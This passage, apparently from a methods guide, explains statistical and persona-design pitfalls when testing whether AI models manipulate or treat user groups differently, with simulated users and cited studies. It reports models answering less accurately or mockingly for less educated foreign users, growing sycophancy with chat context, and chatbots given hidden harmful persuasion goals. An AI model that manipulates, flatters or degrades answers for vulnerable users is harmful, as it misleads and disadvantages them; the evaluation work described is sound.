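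Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call such an interaction removable and warn against drawing firm conclusions from it about the underlying psychological process. A crossover is safer to interpret. If group A moves from 30 to 60 and group B from 45 to 50, group A starts lower and ends higher, so its conviction has risen further on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. The difference also holds on any such scale if the AI raises conviction in one group and lowers it in the other.

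### Ceilings and floors

A group that starts near the top of a scale has little room to move up. Suppose the AI moves group A from 60 to 72 on a 100-point scale, and group B from 92 to 95. Group A moved four times as many points, but group B covered more of its remaining distance to the top (37.5%, compared with 30% for group A). We can't tell from either measure how far group B would have moved with more room.

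Floor effects cause the same problem in tests of propensity. If the scenarios are so mild that the model never manipulates anyone, the measured gap between two personas is zero, even if the model would manipulate one more than the other under stronger pressure.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by using a pilot to choose claims on which both groups start near the middle of the scale. They can also randomly assign the AI to argue for or against the claim, since a group near the top has plenty of room to move down. Or they can compare only participants with similar initial beliefs, using controls from the same group. But people who start at 60 in a group that averages 92 may be unusual for that group, so the result may not apply to its other members.

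### Interaction terms in logistic regression

The choice of scale is easy to overlook when the software sets it. Logistic regression estimates effects in log odds. In the supplement example, with group A coded 1, the coefficient on the group-by-arm term is ln(2.25/1.83), or about 0.20. The positive sign means that the chatbot has a larger effect in group A on the log-odds scale, even though it adds 5 more buyers per 100 people in group B than in group A.

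Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, warned economists that the interaction in probabilities can differ in size from what the coefficient suggests and can even have the opposite sign. Standard software also didn't calculate its statistical significance. The mismatch arises because the curve that turns log odds into probabilities is S-shaped. An odds ratio of 2 raises a rate of 5% to 9.5%, one of 50% to 67%, and one of 95% to 97.4%, so two groups can have the same odds ratio but very different numbers of extra buyers.

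The mistake was common. Norton, Wang and Ai report in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* that 72 articles in economics journals between 1980 and 2000 used interaction terms in nonlinear models, and that none interpreted the coefficient correctly. In sociology, Mize found that 50 of 53 articles in a leading journal judged an interaction's significance from the coefficient alone.

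Several replies defend the coefficient or limit the criticism. Buis (2010), in *Stata tip 87*, argues that it is a valid answer to a question about ratios. In his data on American women, a college degree multiplied the odds of having a high-level job by about 2.5 for white women and 3.6 for Black women, though the two ratios did not differ significantly. White women started with higher odds, so a degree added more to their odds (0.47, against 0.36 for Black women). Both descriptions are accurate, but only the ratio adjusts for the different starting odds. Greene (2010) doubts that significance tests on such quantities are informative and suggests ways to examine the effects without them.

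Puhani, in *The Treatment Effect, the Cross Difference, and the Interaction Term*, shows that the criticism doesn't apply to difference-in-differences studies, which estimate the effect of a treatment that only one group receives. That exception doesn't apply here, because both groups use the AI and we want to compare its effects on them.

The most useful reply for evaluators is Simonsohn's *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (2017). He imagines a school that texts parents when a student misses homework. The texts can't raise the grades of students who would have got an A anyway, so someone who wants to know how many more A grades the texts produce should use the difference in probabilities. But those students may still become more involved in the class. If grades are only a stand-in for involvement, Simonsohn recommends the logit coefficient, because the ceiling on grades can hide changes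 in involvement.

By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to know how many older users will buy the supplement should compare differences. A psychologist who wants to know whether older people are less able to resist sales pressure has some reason to prefer the coefficient. But the coefficient correctly accounts for the ceiling only if the logistic curve describes how pressure affects purchases, and Loftus argues that researchers seldom know whether it does.

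Evaluators who fit a logistic regression can still report differences in rates by using the model to predict each group's rate with and without the AI, then subtracting one from the other. Dow and colleagues note that this takes only a few lines of code.

### Thresholds and subsets

Some outcome measures reduce a continuous change to a yes or no. For example, the "flipped belief" measure of Akbulut and colleagues counts participants who cross the midpoint of the scale, and includes only those who started on the opposite side from the AI. Both features can make groups that respond identically appear to differ.

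Suppose that the AI moves everyone in two groups of 1,000 by exactly 10 points, and that nobody moves in the control condition.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Began opposed | 200 | 600 |
| Began opposed, less than 10 points from the midpoint | 120 | 180 |
| Flipped, as a share of those who began opposed | 60% | 30% |
| Flipped, as a share of the whole group | 12% | 18% |
| Average shift | 10 points | 10 points |

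Group A looks twice as vulnerable by the usual flip rate, because its few opponents were mostly close to the midpoint. But Group B looks more vulnerable when flips are counted as a share of the whole group, because more of its members started with a belief that could be flipped.

Randomization makes the opponents in group A's AI arm comparable to those in its control arm, but not to the opponents in group B. In a group where almost everyone supports a policy, the few opponents may be stubborn dissenters or people who misread the question.

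A threshold makes sense when crossing it has consequences, as when a voter changes sides. Even then, evaluators should also report the average shift and how far each group's members started from the threshold. They can also weight the opponents in one group so that their initial beliefs match those of the opponents in the other group, which would make the flip rates in the example equal.

### Standardized effects and overlap

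To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the outcome. This can mislead when the outcome varies more in one group than in another. Suppose the AI moves both groups by 5 points, and the standard deviation is 10 points in group A and 25 in group B. If researchers divide by each group's own standard deviation, the standardized effects are 0.5 and 0.2, and group A looks 2.5 times as vulnerable as group B.

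Group B's larger spread may reflect measurement error rather than more varied opinions. If its members answered a badly translated question, random errors would widen the spread and shrink the standardized effect. When both groups used the same scale, it is safer to compare the effects in points or to divide both by the same standard deviation.

Standardized differences are more useful for judging how much two groups overlap. By a common convention, 0.2 standard deviations is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If outcomes follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, these differences mean:

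| Difference between the means | Overlap of the two distributions | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 92% | 56% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 80% | 64% |
| 0.8 standard deviations | 69% | 71% |

With a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, knowing which group a person belongs to barely helps predict their outcome. A safeguard limited to the higher group would miss everyone in the lower group who needs it. The relative difference between the groups is larger at the extremes. If 1% of the lower group exceeds some very high score, about 1.7% of the higher group does.

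Two groups can overlap more in their outcomes than in their vulnerability, because beliefs also shift with mood, careless answers and much else. Suppose that individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, while the AI's true effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of only 5. A 4-point gap between groups is then 0.2 standard deviations of the outcome but 0.8 of the true effect, so the groups overlap by 92% in outcomes but only 69% in vulnerability. Researchers rarely know the standard deviation of the true effect, because in most experiments they observe each person either with the AI or without it, but not both.

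### Judge scores as distances

Judge models often rate manipulation from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, and evaluators average the scores. Averaging treats every step on the scale as an equal increase in manipulation. But if 2 stands for mild flattery, 3 for a one-sided argument and 4 for a serious lie, the step from 3 to 4 may be larger than the step from 2 to 3.

Suppose every conversation with group A scores 3, while 60% of those with group B score 2 and 40% score 4. Group A has the higher average score, 3.0 against 2.8. But if the evaluator decides that the scores 1 to 5 represent harms of 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10, group B has the higher average harm, 3 against 2, even though a higher score still means more harm.

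Evaluators can check for this by reporting the share of each group's conversations at or above each score. If one group's share is at least as high at every score, and higher at one or more, that group has the higher average however the evaluator spaces the scores. In the example, group A has more conversations at 3 or above (100% against 40%) but fewer at 4 or above (0% against 40%), so the ranking depends on how much worse a 4 is than a 3.

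### Is the difference large enough to matter?

Even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so before they see the data, evaluators need to choose the smallest difference that would matter. Otherwise they can set that threshold just above or below the difference they found.

That choice also lets them support a claim that two groups do not differ in any meaningful way, which a non-significant result can't do. They can use an equivalence test, which assumes that the difference is at least as large as the chosen margin and checks whether the data rule this out.

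Suppose the margin is 4 points in either direction, and the estimated difference in effects is 1 point with a standard error of 1.2. The evaluator runs two one-sided tests:

- The estimate is 3 points below +4, or 2.5 standard errors, so p = 0.006.
- The estimate is 5 points above −4, or 4.2 standard errors, so p is far below 0.001.

Both p-values are below 0.05, so she can conclude that the difference is smaller than 4 points either way. The test gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. (The interval is 90% because each of the two tests uses 5%.) With the same margin, four studies might give:

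| Estimated difference | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4.2 | −4.0 to 10.0 | −5.3 to 11.3 | Undecided |
| 1 point | 1.2 | −1.0 to 3.0 | −1.4 to 3.4 | No meaningful difference |
| 1 point | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Significant, but too small to matter |
| 8 points | 1.5 | 5.5 to 10.5 | 5.1 to 10.9 | Large enough to matter |

The first row is the earlier study with effects of 8 and 5 points, which can't show that the groups are alike either.

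Showing that two groups are equivalent takes about as many people as detecting a difference between them, so most studies that are too small to find a vulnerable group are also too small to rule one out. In the earlier example, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups of equal size took about 3,140 people. If the true difference is zero, the same study needs about 3,420 people for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is below 5 points.

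The margin should depend on the harm. If the supplement chatbot's effect is 2 points larger among older users, it causes 20,000 more purchases per million older users than per million younger ones. A developer might accept that for a cheap supplement. But suppose the outcome is losing one's savings to a scam, and the AI raises the rate from 1% to 2% among younger users and from 1% to 5% among older ones. The effects differ by only 3 points, which is within the 4-point margin, yet the AI causes four times as many of these losses per million older users as per million younger ones.

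## What else changes when a persona is written into a prompt?

A large, precisely estimated gap between two personas can have little to do with the trait the evaluator credits for it. Suppose she compares "a 72-year-old widow who loves chatting about her garden" with "a 30-year-old accountant" and calls the difference an effect of age. The first description is also longer and friendlier, and it suggests loneliness, free time and perhaps a small pension. Any of these could change how the model under test behaves.

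Some personas specify the behavior that the evaluator is trying to measure. If the older persona "tends to accept advice" and the younger one "checks everything online", a simulated user that follows its instructions will accept more bad advice when it plays the older one. The evaluator has then measured how well the simulator follows instructions. She can still use "tends to accept advice" to test whether a model targets compliant users, but she has to include it in both the older and younger personas.

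### Information equivalence

Political scientists met this problem when they described imaginary countries and people to survey respondents. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, state the condition that such experiments need. Let Z be the version of the text that a respondent reads (0 or 1), and B the respondent's beliefs about everything the experiment is supposed to hold constant. The two versions are information equivalent if

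B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent.

Random assignment doesn't guarantee that only the stated attribute changes, because people who learn one fact infer others. Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and told some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. They also asked about ten background features, such as the country's region, wealth and main religion ten years earlier. These questions served as placebo tests, since the answers should not have depended on which version people read. With the basic text, the answers to all ten differed significantly between versions. Respondents who read about a democracy were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian ally of the United States.

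Dafoe and colleagues then tried three remedies:

- **Asking respondents to think in the abstract** made little difference.
- **Stating more details**, such as trade and alliances, reduced the differences on those details and closely related ones, but not on region, wealth or religion.
- **Describing an accident that decided the matter** worked best. In this version, an assassin shot the president of a fragile democracy, who either survived or died, and the country stayed democratic or became a dictatorship.

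All the versions led to the same broad conclusion, that Americans are less willing to attack a democracy. A failure of information equivalence therefore doesn't always overturn a result, but researchers can't tell whether it has without checking.

The third remedy suits only some traits of a persona. An evaluator can write that one user is richer than another because of a lottery win, but no similar chance event could plausibly explain why a user is 72. Dafoe and colleagues see the same difficulty with race.

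How much the model's guesses matter depends on the claim. If a real user mentions that she is 72, the model can make the same guesses about her. If it then manipulates her because it assumes she is lonely, stating her age has still left her worse off. An evaluator who wants to know what happens when users state their age therefore doesn't need to control for these guesses, but one who claims that age itself explains the difference does. For either claim, the evaluator has to remove the differences she introduced herself, such as the garden.

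### Ways of telling a model who the user is

| Method | Example | What else it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated label | "The user is a Hispanic woman" | Draws attention to the trait and to stereotypes about it |
| Name | "Ms. Garcia" | Suggests nationality, class or age as well |
| Dialect or non-native English | A request with unusual grammar | The request itself, including how clear it is |
| Biography | A paragraph about the user's life | Length, tone, interests and implied wealth |
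| Chat history | Two weeks of real conversations | Topics, length and everything else about that person |

How a prompt presents a persona can matter more than its exact wording. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to play people from 15 groups defined by gender and by race or ethnicity. They signalled the group with a label, form-like fields or a title and surname. They also varied how the model took on the role: "You are...", "Think of..." or an interview in which the person had already answered questions about their identity. Each template had two phrasings.

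One of their measures counts words that a model uses significantly more often for one group than for a reference group, such as "resilience" for Black personas. In self-descriptions by Llama 3.3 70B, these counts had a standard deviation across groups of about 14 words when the prompt stated the group's label, but only about 8 when it used a surname. The interview format reduced the standard deviation by a similar amount, while switching between the two phrasings changed it by less than one word. Paraphrases of one template can therefore produce similar results that differ from those of another template.

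Labels also changed the language of the replies. The prompts were in English, but when Gemma 3 27B was given a Hispanic persona with the wording "You are", it wrote 36.5% of its self-descriptions in another language. With the wording "Think of", the figure was 69.5%, and with surnames or the interview format it was zero. An evaluator who used labels could therefore be comparing Spanish transcripts with English ones.

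Names have drawbacks too. Lutz and colleagues found that models sometimes mistook surnames associated with Black Americans for French ones, portraying a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. When Dafoe and colleagues repeated a survey experiment on welfare, respondents who read about "Latoya" instead of "Emily" made different guesses about her childhood and future children, even when the text described her as a good or bad worker. Names may also produce smaller gaps between groups because the model doesn't recognize the group the name is meant to signal.

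### Biographies

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short first-person biography before each of 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all from 2024. For one set of biographies, they asked GPT-4 to describe someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", in some cases adding that the person "speaks poor English". Those biographies could differ in hobbies, home town and much else. To isolate education, the researchers also wrote pairs with the same hobbies and very similar language. The percentages of science questions answered correctly were:

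| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy was 25.5 points lower with the biography of a less educated Iranian than with that of a more educated one, but the same gap for the American biographies was only 2.4 points. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed. Llama 3 was less accurate with any biography than with none, and it was more accurate for the less educated American than for the more educated one.

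A model's accuracy can also change a lot with the text of the biography, even when the country and level of education stay the same. In a second set, the educated users' biographies were real, fully anonymized ones of PhD students, while GPT-4 again wrote most of those for less educated users. With this set, Llama 3 answered about 90% of the science questions correctly for educated Americans, compared with 67% for the educated American in the table. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no systematic difference between human-written and generated biographies, but this 22-point gap is larger than most of the gaps between groups. Claude still did worse for less educated Iranians, but by about 12 points instead of 25.5, so the direction of that result is more believable than its size.

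It is also unclear whether the models took the biographies as descriptions of the user or as parts to play, because the prompt didn't specify. Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. Some of these replies imitate uneducated speech, and one opens with the stage direction "*speaks in simple, broken English*". Claude may have been mocking the user, or it may have been playing the person in the biography, in which case its wrong answers could be part of the act. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by stating that the biography describes the user.

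Adding any profile to a prompt can affect a model's score more than what the profile contains. Before the factorial test described earlier, Fang and colleagues gave 15 models 30 detailed profiles, each in an advantaged and a disadvantaged version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% on the emotion test with no profile, 80.1% with advantaged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. Adding an advantaged profile lowered its score by about 11 points, and switching to a disadvantaged one lowered it by about 3 more. The two versions differed in family, friends, money and career all at once. Fang and colleagues found that such complex personas made it hard to isolate demographic effects, so they used simpler ones in the factorial test.

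### Real chat histories

An evaluator who uses real conversations doesn't have to invent the user, but she can no longer change one trait at a time. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* shows how to separate out at least one other influence, the length of the context. Its 38 participants, all students at American colleges, used a chatbot for two weeks and sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts in which the person asking was in the wrong, and counted the replies that didn't even hint at this. Each model answered with no context, with a participant's real chats, with a short memory profile a model extracted from those chats, or with unrelated chats of the same length.

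The unrelated chats work as a placebo. They raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of uncritical replies by 9 percentage points, while real chats raised it by 12, so most of that increase may have had nothing to do with the user. For Llama 4 Scout, the increases were 15 and 25 points. (The researchers had to exclude many of Llama's contexts because it replied with gibberish.)

Memory profiles had a much larger effect on some models: 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. But the prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalize the answer, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either real chats or profiles.

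The study found no significant differences by gender or political views. With only 38 people, it could easily have missed them.

### When the simulated user changes with the arm

A simulated user can also change between the arms of an experiment, even when its persona stays the same. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. Suppose a simulator plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the simulator may write the replies of a serious athlete, because such coaches usually talk to athletes. If the coach speaks generally, it may write the replies of someone less active. A real man would start either conversation equally fit, but the simulator uses the whole conversation to fill in whatever the persona leaves out.

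For this reason, Lin and colleagues compare an experiment on simulated users to an observational study, in which different kinds of people end up in different arms. Write M(a, p) for the average outcome when AI version a talks to the kind of users that the simulator produces in arm p. Version 1 is manipulative and version 0 is neutral. The evaluator observes M(1, 1) − M(0, 0), which mixes the effect of the AI with the change of users. The part due to the change of users, called selection bias, is M(1, 1) − M(1, 0) under the manipulative AI and M(0, 1) − M(0, 0) under the neutral one. Then

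true effect = observed effect − average of the two selection biases.

Suppose the persona describes the user only as a 72-year-old woman. Suppose also that trusting users buy a useless supplement 60% of the time after talking to the manipulative AI and 40% of the time after talking to the neutral one, while wary users buy it 30% and 20% of the time, respectively. The simulator writes more trusting users in response to a pushy seller, so 80% of users are trusting in the manipulative arm and 50% in the neutral arm.

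| | Users as simulated in the manipulative arm | Users as simulated in the neutral arm |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative AI | M(1, 1) = 54% | M(1, 0) = 45% |
| Neutral AI | M(0, 1) = 36% | M(0, 0) = 30% |

The observed effect is 54 − 30 = 24 points. The selection biases are 9 and 6 points, averaging 7.5, so the true effect is 24 − 7.5 = 16.5 points. The formula explains the error, but the evaluator can't use it to correct the error because they never observe M(1, 0) or M(0, 1).

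When evaluators compare groups, the bias cancels out only if it is equally large in both. Suppose the younger personas respond in the same way as the older ones, but their descriptions specify how trusting each user is, and 65% are trusting in both arms. The observed effect for younger users is then 16.5 points, which is correct. The evaluator would report that older users are more vulnerable by 7.5 points, although the only difference is that the simulator had to fill in more about the older personas.

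### Detecting and reducing drift

Lin and colleagues detect drift with negative control outcomes, which are facts about the user that the AI could not have changed. After the conversation, they ask the simulated user about its race, citizenship or political party, putting each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer can't influence another. If the answers differ between arms, the simulated users also differ between arms.

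They measure the difference by the total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = ½ × the sum, over all possible answers, of |share in arm 1 − share in arm 0|.

If a persona claims to be a Democrat in 50% of conversations in one arm and 30% in the other, a Republican in 30% and 50%, and an independent in 20% of both, the total variation distance (TVD) is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2. A TVD of 0 means both arms have the same mix of answers, and 1 means their answers don't overlap.

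Chance alone pushes the TVD above zero, even without drift. If a simulated user answers a yes-or-no question at random, the TVD averages about 0.10 with 30 conversations per arm and about 0.25 with five. Evaluators can estimate this baseline for their own data by shuffling the arm labels and recalculating the TVD.

To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues fill in the persona step by step:

1. Run both arms and calculate the average TVD.
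2. If it is above a chosen threshold, ask the simulated users about further attributes after the conversation in each arm.
3. For each persona, pick one of the answers at random from both arms together, and add it to the persona.
4. Start again with the longer persona in both arms, without the earlier conversations.

The experiment covered six models in three settings. In the survey setting, simulated users read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then said how important it was to reduce illegal immigration. In the other two, they talked to an AI that spoke well or badly of a book or film, then said how likely they were to read or watch it. At first, the personas specified only age and sex. Most models played 100 personas with 30 trials each, but Gemini 3 Flash played only 10 with five trials each, so its results are much less certain.

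Drift appeared in all three settings before any adjustment, though two of the weaker models showed very little in the film setting. Lin and colleagues suggest that better models may drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from the context. Adding attributes reduced drift for many models, and the observed effects changed over the first few rounds before settling. The adjustment did little for GPT-OSS-20B in the book and film settings.

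Drift depended on the order of the attributes. In the survey setting, several models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, drifted more after the researchers added region, income, education and marital status, the generic traits that evaluators usually use to build personas. Drift fell when they added religion, and fell again when they added questions about the topic itself, such as whether the user's work depends on immigrant labour.

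Negative controls can also mislead. If a control has little to do with the traits that drift, the TVD stays low while the bias remains. The TVD can also rise without any drift if the conversation could change a real person's answer. Some controls in the survey setting were opinions on issues such as terrorism. A statement about borders might change those opinions in a real person, so they are weaker evidence than race.

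The adjustment needs particular care in a test of vulnerability. In the book and film settings, one added question was how easily others' opinions influence the user. If the simulator answers "very easily" for more of the older personas, step 3 writes that vulnerability into those personas.

### Stating a trait doesn't always hold it fixed

An evaluator might instead give both personas the same neutral statement, such as "she is neither especially trusting nor especially wary". Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested whether such statements work. They changed one trait of a persona, such as its appetite for risk, and checked whether this also changed an unrelated choice, such as whether to pick a bright or a muted phone case. The prompt left the colour preference unstated, gave a definite preference or said that the user had none. They counted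 a choice as shifting if its total variation distance (TVD) between the two risk levels was above 0.15.

In tests of five open models on 477 cases, the unrelated choice stayed stable in at least 96% of cases when the prompt gave the user a definite preference. When the prompt said that the user had no preference, the choice shifted in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. The models could correctly report that the user had no preference even when risk appetite affected the choice, so asking a simulated user about its traits doesn't show that those traits are under control. In simulated investment decisions, adding irrelevant colour labels to the brochures changed the estimated effect of risk appetite by 25.5 percentage points.

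The gap varied widely between models. When choosing between equally vivid red and blue, two models hardly shifted, while two others shifted on more than 80% of the items. The models were fairly small and the choices were simple two-way ones, so these percentages may not hold in long conversations with larger models.

A definite statement is more reliable, but with some definite preferences, models responded less to the trait the researchers wanted to study. Also, if every persona is "very wary", the results describe only wary people.

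### A design for one comparison

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model manipulates users more when it is told that they are 72 rather than 42. She writes 50 short biographies that would suit either age, so none mentions school or retirement. She makes an older and a younger version of each, and writes each version once with the house number 14 and once with 41. She uses each persona in four scenarios, which makes 50 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 800 conversations. She puts the persona in the prompt of the model under test and states that it describes the user. A second model, the auditor, writes the user's messages.

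| Precaution | What it guards against | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs that differ only in age | Differences in length, tone and interests | Whatever the model infers from the age |
| Four wordings, two as sentences and two as form fields, rotated across scenarios | A gap that belongs to one wording | Names, dialects and chat histories may give other results |
| A placebo trait, the house number | Mistaking a reaction to any edit for a reaction to age | A house number carries less meaning than most traits |
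| The same scenario text for everyone | Riskier topics for older users | A scenario may seem more natural at one age |
| An auditor that can't see the persona | More trusting messages on behalf of older users | The model's replies may reveal the age |

The wordings are a sample of those she could have used, like the personas, and the analysis should treat them as one.

Suppose the model manipulates in 30% of the 400 conversations with older versions and 20% of those with younger ones. For the house numbers, which serve as the placebo, the rates are 26% and 24%. Each gap has a standard error of about 3 points if we ignore clustering, so chance could easily produce the 2-point placebo gap but is unlikely to produce the 10-point age gap. A placebo gap of 8 points would have suggested a fault in the test.

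This design deliberately leaves out how older people write and what they ask about. The auditor's messages are no more typical of a 72-year-old than of a 42-year-old, so the result shows only how the model reacts to a stated age.

To find out why the model reacts, the evaluator can ask it, in separate copies of the prompt, to guess each user's income, health and household. If it guesses that the older users live alone, she can repeat the test with both versions of the prompt saying that the user lives with a spouse. The prompts have to say this definitely, since a neutral statement may not hold the trait fixed. If the gap falls from 10 points to 4, the assumption that older users live alone may explain much of it. But the fall of 6 points has a standard error of about 4.3, so she would need about four times as many conversations in each test to detect it reliably.

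## Do simulated personas respond as the real groups do?

Careful prompts can remove accidental differences between two personas, but they can't make a simulated 72-year-old respond like a real one. When an evaluator compares the AI's effect on two simulated groups, what she measures is

simulated difference = real difference + (simulator's error for group A − simulator's error for group B).

To compare real groups using simulated ones, we need to know whether the simulator's errors are similar across groups. If a simulator overstates the effect of manipulation by 10 points for everyone, the errors cancel and the estimated difference between groups is still correct. If it overstates the effect by 10 points for older users and 2 points for younger ones, the estimated difference is off by 8 points.

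### PANDORA's gap of 15 points

In *Persuasion at Play*, Borah, Mihalcea and Perez-Rosas (2026) study persuasion and misinformation using simulated users, with a framework called PANDORA. They ask language models to adopt a demographic identity, then measure how often the models correctly judge whether a claim is true or false. This correctness rate differed by up to 15 percentage points between simulated groups.

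The first version of the work, *Persuasion at Play* (2025), describes six identities: younger, older, male, female, urban and rural. Each prompt simply told the model to adopt one of them. The agents judged claims, discussed them in uniform or mixed groups, and read persuasive arguments. Their accuracy rose after they read arguments written by a language model and fell after they read arguments written by people. Urban, younger and female agents were more accurate in both cases.

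The researchers made two comparisons with people, the first using published research, which also describes older and rural people as more susceptible to misinformation. But a language model may have been trained on that research, so it could repeat the finding without simulating anyone's reasoning. The agents' gender result didn't match earlier work on misinformation, and the researchers linked it instead to a study of men's trust in their own group. A match is weak evidence if researchers can choose which human finding to compare with after seeing the results.

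They also collected judgments from people and found what they call a moderate correlation, 0.41, between the correctness rates of models and people across individual claims. The 2025 version had only four participants from each demographic group. If people's correctness rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap between two groups of four has a standard error of 14 points, so this sample could not confirm a gap of 15 points.

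### Testing simulated groups against real ones

A follow-up, *Belief-Sim* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026), describes PANDORA's human data as judgments by 318 participants on three claims each, and adds 409 participants who each judged 100 claims. The researchers asked three small open models to predict whether a given person would believe a claim. Telling the models the person's demographic group made predictions slightly worse than telling them nothing. Adding typical beliefs of that group, taken from the World Values Survey, raised accuracy from 83.8% to about 92% on the PANDORA data, but by only 2 percentage points on the larger set. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers tried several kinds of belief and reported the one that worked best.

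The researchers then swapped the demographic label and kept the claim the same. Swapping the level of education changed 30.2% of Llama's answers but only 7.8% of Qwen's. To check whether such changes reflected real differences, they selected claims that people in both groups had believed equally often. For these claims, swapping the education label still changed 21.6% of Llama's answers, compared with 0.7% of Qwen's. These figures don't measure the gap between groups, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. But an evaluator who used Llama could easily find an effect of education that would not appear with Qwen and did not appear among the people in the sample.

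Choi, Young and Ferrara tested richer profiles in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026). They used surveys of 486 Americans on public health, 377 Americans on climate change and 708 South Koreans on pandemic politics. Respondents had rated the accuracy of several false claims and their own willingness to share them. The researchers described each respondent's demographics, attitudes, habits and social network to language models, then asked the models the same questions.

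All these traits together explained between 4% and 23% of the variance in people's answers, but between 58% and 87% in simulated respondents' answers. This can exaggerate the gap between groups. If membership in one of two equally sized groups explains a share R² of the variance, the groups' averages differ by 2√R² standard deviations. A simulator that raised the share explained by one trait from 4% to 64% would therefore quadruple the gap, from 0.4 to 1.6 standard deviations.

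The simulated answers depended too much on attitudes and habits such as trust in science, political leaning and social media use. Social networks had almost no influence on them, although they mattered among real people. A simulation could therefore overstate a gap between political parties and miss one between isolated and well-connected users.

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested whether the groups that differ most in reality also differ most in simulation. For pairs of demographic groups, they compared the real disagreement between the two groups with the gap between the model's simulated answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated gaps were proportional to the real disagreements. The correlations were weak or negative for political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites. GPT-4o's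 was −0.37 for websites, and that of a 90-billion-parameter Llama model was about −0.30 for moral dilemmas. A negative correlation means that groups that disagreed more in reality tended to look more alike in the simulation.

More detailed personas didn't help. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between personas' internal representations fell by almost 60% as the descriptions grew from age and gender to a much fuller profile. Smaller internal distances don't necessarily mean more similar behaviour, but in a separate marketing task, personas with only age and gender predicted real outcomes with 61.8% accuracy, compared with about 51% to 53% for detailed customer profiles. The remedy for user drift described earlier, which adds attributes to a persona until the simulated users stop changing between arms, may therefore also shrink the differences between groups.

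None of these tasks involves manipulation. Deciding what to tell a chatbot is closer to it, and *PRIVACYSIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) studied this using 9,400 answers from 1,000 real users in five earlier studies. Nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were given each user's demographics, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, then predicted the user's answers about sharing data. A prediction counted as correct if it matched exactly on a four- or five-point scale, or came within 15 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted 40.4% of answers correctly, and larger models or longer reasoning barely improved accuracy.

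Accuracy was lowest for users with a lot of AI experience. This is a reason to check the simulated average separately for each group, though it doesn't prove that a comparison of experienced and new users would be biased, since a simulator can be wrong about many individuals and still get the average right. The study also found that stated privacy attitudes were often not the best predictor, because people who say they are worried about their data frequently share it anyway. A persona described as "wary" may likewise behave more warily than people who call themselves wary.

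### Can models predict who will change their mind?

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as investing or loneliness. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, while others had a hidden beneficial goal or none. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

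Four language models then read each conversation and the initial rating and predicted the final rating. Their predicted shifts correlated with the actual shifts at 0.38 to 0.46, so the best model accounted for about a fifth of the variance. Its predictions were wrong by 14 points on average.

According to the abstract, models systematically underestimate how far people's beliefs move, but the detailed results are mixed. The actual average shift was 3.3 points. Without personal information about the participants, GPT-4o predicted 2.0, DeepSeek 3.2, Gemini 5.5 and Llama 6.1. An evaluator could therefore conclude that the same chatbot is nearly harmless or quite persuasive, depending on which model plays the users. Llama also overestimated shifts more when the chatbot's goal was harmful, an error that would exaggerate the effect of manipulation in a simulated experiment.

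Giving the models participants' demographics and personality traits hardly changed the correlations. GPT-4o's fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek's improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. These traits may have had little influence on who changed their mind, or the models may not have predicted that influence correctly. Either way, there is little reason to trust a large gap between groups simulated with these models.

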